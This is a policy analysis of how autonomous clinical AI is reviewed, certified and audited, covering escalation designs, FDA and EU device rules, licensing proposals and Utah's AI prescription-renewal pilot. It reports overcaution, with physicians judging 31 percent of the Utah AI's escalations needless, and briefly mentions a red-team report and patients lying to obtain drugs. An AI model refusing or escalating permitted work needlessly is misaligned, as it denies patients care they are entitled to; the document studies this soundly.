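
Professionals can review only the cases that the AI escalates, rather than all or none of them. Suppose that, with the same figures as before, the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and that it can escalate 1,000 cases that include 120 of those errors. The table assumes that reviewers are equally accurate under every design.

| Design | Cases reviewed | Final errors |
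|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 |
| Every case | 10,000 | 394 |
| Escalated cases only | 1,000 | 166 |
| Random 5 percent | 500 | 210 |

Reviewing only the escalated cases reduces errors because 12 percent of them are wrong, rather than 2 percent. At that error rate, review helps as long as *f* is below about 7 percent. An experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports this design. The AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time on a rating task. Accuracy rose to 89.3 percent when people took over the cases on which the AI had low confidence, and to 91.3 percent when those people also saw evidence the AI had collected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results when people and AI divided the work, although their analysis cannot show that the division was the cause.

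The weakness of this design is that 80 errors in the example never reach a reviewer. *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) compares the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. The two medical researchers consider AI much worse at recognising its limits than at answering exam questions, and they warn that important information can get lost when it hands a patient to a doctor. The clinic should therefore not rely only on the AI's confidence to decide which cases to escalate. It can also send every case in which a mistake would be grave, such as a request for a dangerous drug, to a professional who has access to the patient as well as the AI's summary.

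Reviewing a random sample of cases does little to protect the patients in the sample and nothing to protect the others. Its purpose is to measure the AI's error rate, including errors made with high confidence, so the reviewers should decide each case without seeing the AI's answer. If a reviewer disagrees with the AI, a second professional should check the case before anyone changes the result. Reviewing every case is most useful at the start, when nobody knows how often the AI is wrong, as in Utah's trials of AI prescribing. Even then, the clinic should record both answers and find out which was right. Otherwise it will learn how often its doctors disagree with the AI but not whether their review helps.

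## Ways to certify an AI system for a reserved task

A public body has to give permission before a clinic can stop reviewing every case. That body can approve the software as a product, license it much as it would license a doctor, license the company that runs it, or authorise an ordinary professional firm in which named people are responsible for the software's work. The schemes with the most thorough software testing tend not to specify who may practise with the software. Performance may never be measured at all under the schemes that specify who is in charge.

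| Form of approval | What the regulator approves | Who decides | Main evidence | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device clearance | A product for a stated use | Food and Drug Administration | Equivalence to an earlier device | New review, unless the change is minor or planned |
| EU device certificate | A product and its maker's quality system | An independent certifier | Clinical evaluation and audits | The certifier reviews significant changes |
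| Licence for the AI (proposed) | A system for a defined scope | A new federal board or office | Exams, then supervised work | Fresh tests every year or two |
| Licence for the company (model state bill) | A company and its service | A state official | Results over a provisional period | Version records and annual reports |
| Authorised law firm (England) | A firm with named solicitors | Solicitors Regulation Authority | The firm's controls | The firm manages the change |
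| Authorised self-driving vehicle (Britain) | A vehicle and the company behind it | Transport secretary | Tests against safety principles | The company must keep the vehicle up to standard |

### Approval as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In 2025 the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. A device with no equivalent on the market needs a different route, such as De Novo. IDx-DR, a diabetic eye test that works without a clinician, took that route, and later eye tests could then claim equivalence to it.

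A 510(k) therefore compares a new device with another device rather than with a professional, so performance can slip from one generation to the next. The FDA can limit this by setting its own testing requirements for every device of a given type. It also checks much besides accuracy. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* tested general-purpose AI models on retinal images, but notes that it tested none of the other requirements for an autonomous device, such as a proper quality management system.

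So far, language models have fitted this procedure only when their makers have severely restricted them. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The product talks with patients through a language model, but a fixed protocol determines what it does, and a clinician supervises it.

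A clearance, like a CE mark, does not override a law that reserves the task for a physician, so H.R. 8526 would have to amend the mammography statute.

In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies issue the certificates. Governments designate them, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it, so they have the same conflict of interest as auditors. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body, and the scrutiny increases with the harm a wrong decision could cause. A certificate lasts at most five years.

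### Changes after approval

If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the maker normally has to submit a new 510(k). The maker can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would be good enough. The FDA approves the plan together with the device. It accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, years before Congress expressly authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's note *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

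This kind of plan suits a maker that wants to retrain its own program on images from a new scanner. It is much less suitable for a product built on another company's language model, because the maker may not know what that company will change or when.

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, has a similar rule. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider of a self-learning system planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need a notified body's certificate. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. It does not require anyone to review each case. An arrangement like Vara's, which monitors each screening site and can return it to full human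 reading, may therefore be enough, although no court has ruled on this. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the maker must declare in the instructions, but sets no number or comparator.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones that date to August 2028 at the latest. Under a separate Commission proposal from December 2025, most of these duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices, which would be regulated mainly by device law.

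In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, asked the FDA for a much larger exemption. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes the proposal, under which a company with one clearance could sell more products of related types without submitting them for review. The exemption would cover software that detects, diagnoses or triages, and the company would have to monitor its products after launch and train their users. Harrison.ai argued that American hospitals were missing out on AI functions already available in Europe.

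In its published comment, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products built on new designs and new data, as well as updates. The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026. AuntMinnie quotes the agency's reply that holding a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient", even in the methods used to develop the cleared device. The agency also mentioned the limits of monitoring products after launch, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

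The FDA had the better argument. By the formula from Littlewood and Strigini used earlier, one good system justifies only about 67 percent confidence that the second will also be good. The agency's own review is also not always slow. It received Harrison.ai's application for a triage product on 28 November 2025 and cleared it 95 days later, according to an FDA record. Collecting the evidence before applying takes longer, but patients need that step most.

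### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argues that device rules work for narrow tools but not for a model that can do many tasks, and proposes licensing such a model instead. A summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compares this plan with the rules for clinicians.

The system would first take a version of the national board exams, with tests for each ability it is supposed to have. It would then work under supervision at accredited hospitals, which Bressman and colleagues compare to a doctor's residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital would still decide whether to use it and could withdraw permission. Every year the system would have to pass updated tests, and its clinical results would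 go to a board, which could put the system on probation, order a repair or revoke the licence. The FDA would keep its role before launch so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states.

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) applies the same idea to systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a system for a rural clinic with few or no doctors left. It would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exam. Clinicians would then review its work on a set number of patients. After that, it would get a one- or two-year licence for a defined scope in that setting. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe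 on its own.

Requiring a median score is stricter than the rule for human candidates, who only have to pass. But language models already do well on these exams, so the supervised period would have to provide most of the evidence. The interview doesn't include a number of patients for that period. Five hundred patients without a serious error would show only that the rate of such errors is below 0.6 percent. Bergman also wants every health system to test the AI on its own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, as a warning against relying on a vendor's reports. The excess recalls at the London screening sites support his point.

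Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. States would continue to regulate supervision and scope of practice. AI health companies are also lobbying for a single national licence, according to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. One licence would spare them up to 50 applications, and it would let a state without its own experts rely on a competent examiner. But one bad decision would expose patients in every state.

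In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the first proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and welcome its flexibility. They consider existing rules adequate for many single-purpose tools. For the rest, they think some central body would still have to assess a model's potential for harm before anyone used it. Bressman and colleagues largely accept this by keeping the FDA involved. The editorial also asks who would be responsible for the AI's decisions, and whether anyone could build licensing boards with the necessary expertise. Such boards would be hard to build because few people can judge both a treatment plan and a machine-learning system, and the companies that need licences also want to hire them.

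The comparison with doctors is weakest on identity and discipline. A doctor who renews a licence is the same person who earned it, but a company can put a new model under an old name overnight, and a yearly exam could leave the change untested for months. Suspension is also more disruptive. Other doctors can usually see a suspended doctor's patients, but if a board suspends a system that handles most routine visits in a rural region, there may be nobody to take over, so the board will be tempted to leave a faulty system running. A licence should therefore depend on a credible plan for returning the work to people.

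### Exams for language models at the FDA

The FDA took up part of this proposal in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that produce text, images or other content. The agency is concerned that such devices may accept too many possible inputs for representative testing to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It is therefore considering competence tests inspired by how clinicians qualify. These would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it.

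Innolitics describes testing in two stages. Testers would first assess the device outside the clinic on up to ten abilities, including recognising emergencies, refusing tasks outside its scope, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count against it. They would then confirm the results in more realistic settings, such as tests on old patient records, silent operation in a hospital or a prospective trial.

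The amount of evidence needed for certification would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor would need less evidence than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA suggests comparing the AI system with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician in practice, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The gap between single readers and the consensus in the Danish screening programme showed that these standards are very different.

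The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this because monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted and companies would not have to pay for large studies before they have revenue. Its clients would benefit from the change. Four months earlier, the FDA had cited the limits of such monitoring when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition. Monitoring works well for errors that become visible quickly, such as the excess recalls in London. But a missed cancer may take two years to appear, so patients would bear the uncertainty that the company had avoided. The FDA could reasonably accept more uncertainty about errors that appear quickly and refuse it for those that take years to appear.

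The paper proposes a voluntary, confidential file in which an outside supplier would describe its model and could promise to announce updates. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose such information, but it could create an incentive by refusing to approve an autonomous product unless the model's supplier promises notice of every change.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers, and Covington thinks formal rules could be months or years away. By November the paper had received more than 500 comments, which gave sharply different advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

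### A state licence for the company

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, wants states to act without waiting for the FDA. Its model bill for states, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license a company to provide medical care through AI. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, has posted a draft of the same bill under the title *Clinical AI Services Act*. The draft becomes ALEC policy only if the legislators on its board approve it.

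A company would first get a provisional licence, normally for two years. To get a full licence, its service would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The head of the state's licensing division would turn this standard into measurable benchmarks and decide each application. Companies would also need malpractice insurance, a medical director and a plan for closing down. Fully autonomous services could prescribe drugs other than controlled substances.

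During the provisional period, the division head could limit the places, conditions and number of patients served, and could require doctors to confirm a set number of decisions first. The limits on place and numbers would not apply to patients whom a doctor certifies as high-need, including people with a terminal illness or several chronic diseases. These limits are meant to contain undiscovered faults, and the exception would lift them for some of the patients whom a fault could hurt most. The exception is easiest to defend for people who cannot see a clinician in time, a group the bill also covers.

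The bill's most unusual feature is its voting rule. The governor would appoint a nine-member advisory board made up of four clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety. Two-thirds of the board, or six members, would have to approve any general rule or benchmark that materially restricts what licensed AI may do or makes it materially harder to enter the market. The four experts could therefore block a stricter accuracy benchmark even if all four clinicians and the public member wanted it. The division head would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients, but neither requirement would apply to loosening a rule.

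Cicero's reason for the voting rule is that professionals might use safety rules to keep out competitors, and the history of licensing partly supports that fear. But the voting rule would also block restrictions that have nothing to do with competition. It would be better to exclude anyone with a financial interest in a medical practice or an AI company and let the rest decide by an ordinary majority.

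Two other provisions would weaken the evidence behind a licence. If the division head missed the deadline, usually 90 days after a complete application, a company that swore it met the requirements would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days. Companies would also have to keep a record of every version of their software for two years so that auditors could reconstruct a decision. But this requirement excludes parts they cannot access, such as another company's language model, and in many products that part makes the decision. The bill requires annual performance reports and would let the division head suspend a licence if results deteriorated, but no clause expressly requires a new test when the model changes.

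The bill also relies on a disputed view of federal law. It treats medical AI as a professional service, which states regulate, rather than a device, which the FDA regulates. One class of licence would not depend on FDA clearance. However, the bill cannot authorise anything that federal law forbids. If the FDA regards a company's software as a device, the company would still need the FDA's permission.

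The federal Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), Schweikert's AI prescribing bill, avoids this conflict by requiring permission from both the state and the FDA. The House sent it to committee in January 2025. Like the mammography bill, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Emanuel said in August that regulation, liability and payment all had to be settled before autonomous medical AI could spread, and that "none of them are set up" (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Utah's sandbox is a partial exception for a few kinds of prescription.

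### A law firm with named solicitors

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most law firms in England and Wales, authorised an AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law, without creating a new kind of licence. The firm uses a language model to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. Its system writes to the debtor and prepares the papers for the small claims court, where most claims are limited to £10,000.

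The regulator applied its ordinary rules for firms. It asked how Garfield would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, which removes the best-known source of invented citations. It also needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for what it produces. Co-founder Philip Young, a lawyer, planned to check all of its output at first and only a sample later.

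This arrangement was quick to set up and makes it clear whom to discipline. The narrow scope also makes serious harm less likely, because money can usually put right a mistake over an unpaid invoice. But the regulator's announcement gave no error rate and no standard of comparison, so the approval is evidence more about the firm's controls than about its software. The client's approval is a weak check on legal points, because people who need help with a court claim are unlikely to spot a legal mistake in it. If the firm replaces its model, the solicitors have to decide how much testing is enough. Leaving that decision to them may be acceptable for small debts, but for prescribing, a regulator would need to see the test results itself.

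### Drivers and pilots

Driving is also a reserved task, although most adults can get a licence, and Britain has legislated to let software do it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle to drive itself in stated places and conditions if it can do so safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer with them than without them. This standard for vehicles is higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

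Under the Act, each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company of good repute and sound finances that is responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act thus divides a human driver's role so that the vehicle supplies the skill, the company answers for the driving and the operator is on hand when something goes wrong. Medicine could divide a doctor's role in the same way, with an approved program, a company that answers for it and a clinic that takes over difficult cases.

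Testing still has limits under the Act, because no company will drive 275 million miles in Britain before launch, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation would require. The Act therefore also requires the government to monitor the vehicles' performance and report on it every year, and it provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. Monitoring is easier here than in medicine because a crash is obvious at once. The government said in 2025 that it would bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

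Aviation regulators have been more cautious about a smaller change. Manufacturers proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. A study commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and led by NLR, the Netherlands' aerospace research centre, concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The pilot on duty might fall ill or asleep, the resting pilot might need time to become fully alert, and nobody would be checking the actions of the one flying. The agency shelved its plans for rules on such flights and turned to technology that helps two pilots. American rules also require airlines to use at least two pilots.

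The study used the right comparator, which was the crew rather than one pilot. Fatal airliner accidents are already so rare that a test could hardly detect a small increase. The benefit of having one pilot fewer was mostly lower costs for airlines. Passengers gain very little from it, whereas even an imperfect eye test helps a patient in a town without an eye specialist.

### What a certificate should state

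A certificate for autonomous use has to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a particular use falls under it. Take a program that clears screening mammograms without a radiologist:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 2.1, with the score below which it clears an image |
| Scope of use | Women aged 50 to 69 without symptoms; ordinary mammograms from listed machines |
| Comparator | Two radiologists who read every image and settle disagreements by consensus |
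| Margin | Sensitivity no more than 3 percentage points lower |
| Escalation rule | Radiologists read every image that scores above the threshold, is of poor quality or falls outside the scope |
| Expiry | After two years, or when the software changes or recall rates leave set limits |

The certificate has to specify the system's settings as well as its version, because in London, adjusting only the threshold sharply changed how many women the same program called back. If the product uses another company's language model, the certificate should also name that model's version.

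Whether a system passes can depend on the comparator and margin. In AITIC, the Spanish trial, radiologists working without AI found 198 cancers, 11 of them in examinations that the program had cleared. If nothing else had changed, leaving the cleared examinations unread would have missed 5.6 percent of the cancers found. That would lower a sensitivity of 72 percent by 4 percentage points, which is more than this margin allows. But the AI also helped radiologists read the remaining images, and the whole service found more cancers than before. The program would therefore fail if the certificate covered only the clearing, but pass if it covered the whole service. A regulator should set a limit for each, because a hospital can use the AI to help radiologists without letting it clear examinations. For prescribing, the regulator should also set a separate limit on serious errors.

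The escalation rule should set a maximum as well as a minimum for how often the system escalates cases, because needless escalation uses up the time the program was supposed to save. The rule also has to identify who receives the cases and how soon they must act, since escalating an urgent case does little good if it then waits in a queue for a week.

An expiry date on the certification requires the company to show that the system still meets the margin. If the company cannot, the work goes back to professionals. Without an expiry date, a regulator that suspects a decline must collect enough cases to prove it, which could take years for missed cancers, and the system keeps running in the meantime.

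## Staged approval and audit: AI prescriptions in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a chatbot to renew a prescription. The health technology company Doctronic runs the chatbot under a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited agreement that suspends specific rules so a company can try a product under supervision. Doctors are due to check every renewal at first and only a small sample later. Utah has published the contract, a formal complaint about it and some of the state's own reasoning, so outsiders can examine this audit more closely than most audits of AI systems.

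### What the contract allows

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, all three parties signed in October 2025. Under the contract, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlawful conduct, such as practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the terms, but the contract does not license the AI. The same promise protects a clinician who is named as the prescriber on a renewal but never deals with the patient. Utah has therefore suspended the personal-performance rule while keeping a professional's name on the prescription. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

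A patient proves their identity through an outside service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, matches the name and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription, for example with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that were due. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or sends the case to a doctor.

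The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The AI may only renew drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. It is also limited to a list of 192 medicines, including vitamins, antidepressants, diabetes pills and blood thinners. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician. These limits remove much of the difficulty of prescribing, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment. The AI's main task is to detect when a drug no longer suits the patient.

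### Three phases without a pass mark

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Benchmarks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | AI's approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

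Press accounts of these phases differ from the contract. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's note, says that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will check 10 percent of cases in phase two. The contract contains neither statement. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), an April letter, describes the phases much as the contract does.

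The law firm's version would be a much better test. The contract sorts its 192 drugs into nine classes, so 250 prescriptions in each class would make 2,250. The actual terms require only 250 patients across all the drugs. If requests were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven of those patients would be taking one of the five drugs for blood clots.

The contract gives no numerical value for any benchmark. It does not specify what rate of agreement would end phase one, or what result would send the AI back to it. The state wrote in its letter that it can cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met", but without values, nobody can determine whether the company has met them. The contract does let the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but the office has not committed to doing so in any particular circumstances.

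None of the benchmarks measures harm to patients. Doctronic must separately report complaints and any bad outcomes it learns of, but the contract sets no deadline for reporting a particular injury. Nor does it set one for the reviews in phase two, which the state's letter says will happen "soon after" the renewal. A doctor may be able to stop a dangerous drug after a dose or two if he or she reads the case the next morning, but not if the review happens a month later.

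Under the contract, the software is also expected to keep changing as clinical outcomes are used to train it further, but the contract does not require a changed system to repeat a phase. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the health law professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than it first received.

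### The study of 500 visits

Doctronic's application relied on a study that compared the company's AI with clinicians in 500 online urgent-care visits. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's authors. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. The results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

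The AI's diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 95 visits, but their treatment plans differed in only 4. In at least 91 visits, the study counted the plans as matching even though the diagnoses differed. Many of these patients may have had minor infections that doctors treat in much the same way whatever the exact cause, or the study may have defined a match loosely. Either way, the 99.2 percent agreement on treatment is poor evidence that the AI can recognise cases in which the right diagnosis changes the treatment.

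Experts also reviewed cases in which the diagnoses differed, and judged that the AI performed better than the clinician in 36.1 percent of them. That is a reasonable result against qualified clinicians, but the clinician did at least as well in the rest.

The study's main weakness is that it tested urgent-care visits rather than renewals. An urgent-care patient describes a new complaint, but a patient renewing a blood-pressure drug may feel well while their kidneys are deteriorating, so the AI has to look for a problem the patient has not mentioned. Even for urgent care, 500 visits are too few to measure rare, serious errors reliably.

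### The first five months

In May the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the rest. Applying the published percentages to 1,000 requests gives these numbers:

| Result | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
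| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated, physician thought this overcautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97 percent. The first physician withheld approval from the rest because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Neither physician was ready to approve the remaining 3 percent, so without review, about 300 such renewals would be issued in every 10,000. Most of those patients would probably not be harmed, but the published figures don't show how many would be.

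The 97 percent figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician looked only at cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. Suppose that second physicians had also read the renewals that the first ones approved, and had questioned 9 percent of them. Both physicians would then have approved only 83 percent (0.91 × 0.91). The state could have published either 97 or 83 percent for the same AI, depending on which cases got a second review. The first physicians' approval rate of 91 percent is a fairer measure than either.

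In slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the State of Utah says that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The five-month figures cannot establish this because they include second opinions only on disputed cases, and two physicians may agree much more often on ordinary ones.

The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Their agreement is one of the benchmarks for moving to the next phase, where the company can issue renewals without paying a physician to approve each one first. Doctronic therefore benefits when they agree, which could sway even an honest reviewer who is unsure about a borderline case.

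Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. If phase one stayed within its limit of 250 patients and each made one request, the AI recommended at most about 180 renewals. For a sample of that size, a 91 percent agreement rate has a plausible range of roughly 86 to 94 percent.

The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about a recent fall, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the physician would probably make the same mistake. The agreement rate therefore mostly measures how well the AI decides from its notes, and much less how good those notes are.

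The escalations seem more reassuring. Physicians considered 31 percent of them overcautious, and the state called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome". Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The tuned system may also stop escalating some cases that physicians thought the AI was right to escalate, so it ought to go through phase one again.

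### What the state knows about safety

About three months after the pilot's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had notified it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its physicians disagreed with the AI, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

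A physician approved every renewal before the pharmacy received it, so this record reflects the safety of the AI and the physician together and provides little evidence about autonomous use. The absence of reports is also weak evidence of safety, because a patient who goes to hospital with a bleeding stomach may not connect it with a renewal six weeks earlier, and the hospital may not know that an AI was involved.

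The state also mentions a red-team report, in which outside testers deliberately tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The state says that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard limits prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. That is a fair answer for blood-pressure pills, which few people would lie to obtain. It is less convincing for the muscle relaxants and erection drugs on the list, since a person may want those badly enough to hide a heart condition. The physicians reviewing the AI's work cannot tell how often this happens, because the notes look normal when a patient lies successfully.

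The state had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as praise for the chatbot's availability at night and in several languages. It planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) had reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. If the pilot was still in phase one because Doctronic had not yet reached 250 patients, the next 1,000 would take more than two years at the same pace. The contract lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to 12 months, so phase three might never begin under it.

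### The licensing board's demand to stop

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it started. They also argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

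The state refused the next day. It wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It invited the board to look at the data and help assess future pilots. In a footnote, it added that the board should have agreed on its own letter in a public meeting.

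The state's answer holds for phase one, but the board objected mainly to what comes afterwards. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) states this objection more clearly, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to use independently.

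The board describes how renewals should work. The state points out that in ordinary clinics, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient's recent results. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can also give emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The AI should be compared with this ordinary practice, but nobody has measured how often ordinary renewals go wrong in Utah, so neither the board nor the state can say whether the AI would be an improvement.

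The state has since set up a joint working group with the board. It also has an advisory group on AI in healthcare that includes doctors, a pharmacist and Mello, one of the pilot's critics. Consulting these people before January would have taken little effort. The state's slides mention about 40 proposals for new pilots, and each will need reviewers who know which drugs are dangerous.

### What dispensing records leave out

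The board's clinical worry led to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, which considers whether the AI should have to see a patient's medical records before renewing a drug. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it does not reliably show kidney tests, blood pressure, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a recent pregnancy. If a hospital doctor told the patient to stop a drug without prescribing another, the old prescription may still look active.

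The office decided to encourage access to records without requiring it. Doctronic would ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and would note why any patients declined. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A strict requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot is most likely to help.

That is a reasonable concern, but the office's main safety argument has a gap. The memorandum says the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list evidently includes some drugs for which records matter. The memorandum explains that kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins, and the list includes metformin and five statins. It also proposes requiring laboratory results for two blood thinners, a clot-preventing drug, and a diuretic, all of which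 are on the list.

The proposed changes are sensible. The office would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of drugs the AI can renew. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the clot-preventing drug clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new painkillers and planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any of these, the case would go to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would see a physician at about day 90. The AI could not renew short courses of steroids. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test.

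The changes still leave out some similar drugs. Ticagrelor is in the same class on the list as clopidogrel and can also cause serious bleeding, but the memorandum does not name it. It also omits furosemide, another diuretic that can disturb the body's salts. Regulators who correct a list drug by drug tend to overlook others with the same risk, so a rule for each class would be safer.

According to its slides, the state has removed one drug, improved the requirements on records and begun an independent evaluation, with outsiders validating the data Doctronic reports. The slides include no results from the evaluation. Validation is useful, but it will mostly confirm that the company counted correctly. To find errors that the AI and its reviewers both make, the evaluators would have to obtain full medical records for some patients and judge for themselves whether each renewal was right.

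### Acne and the later pilots

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the pilot has three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

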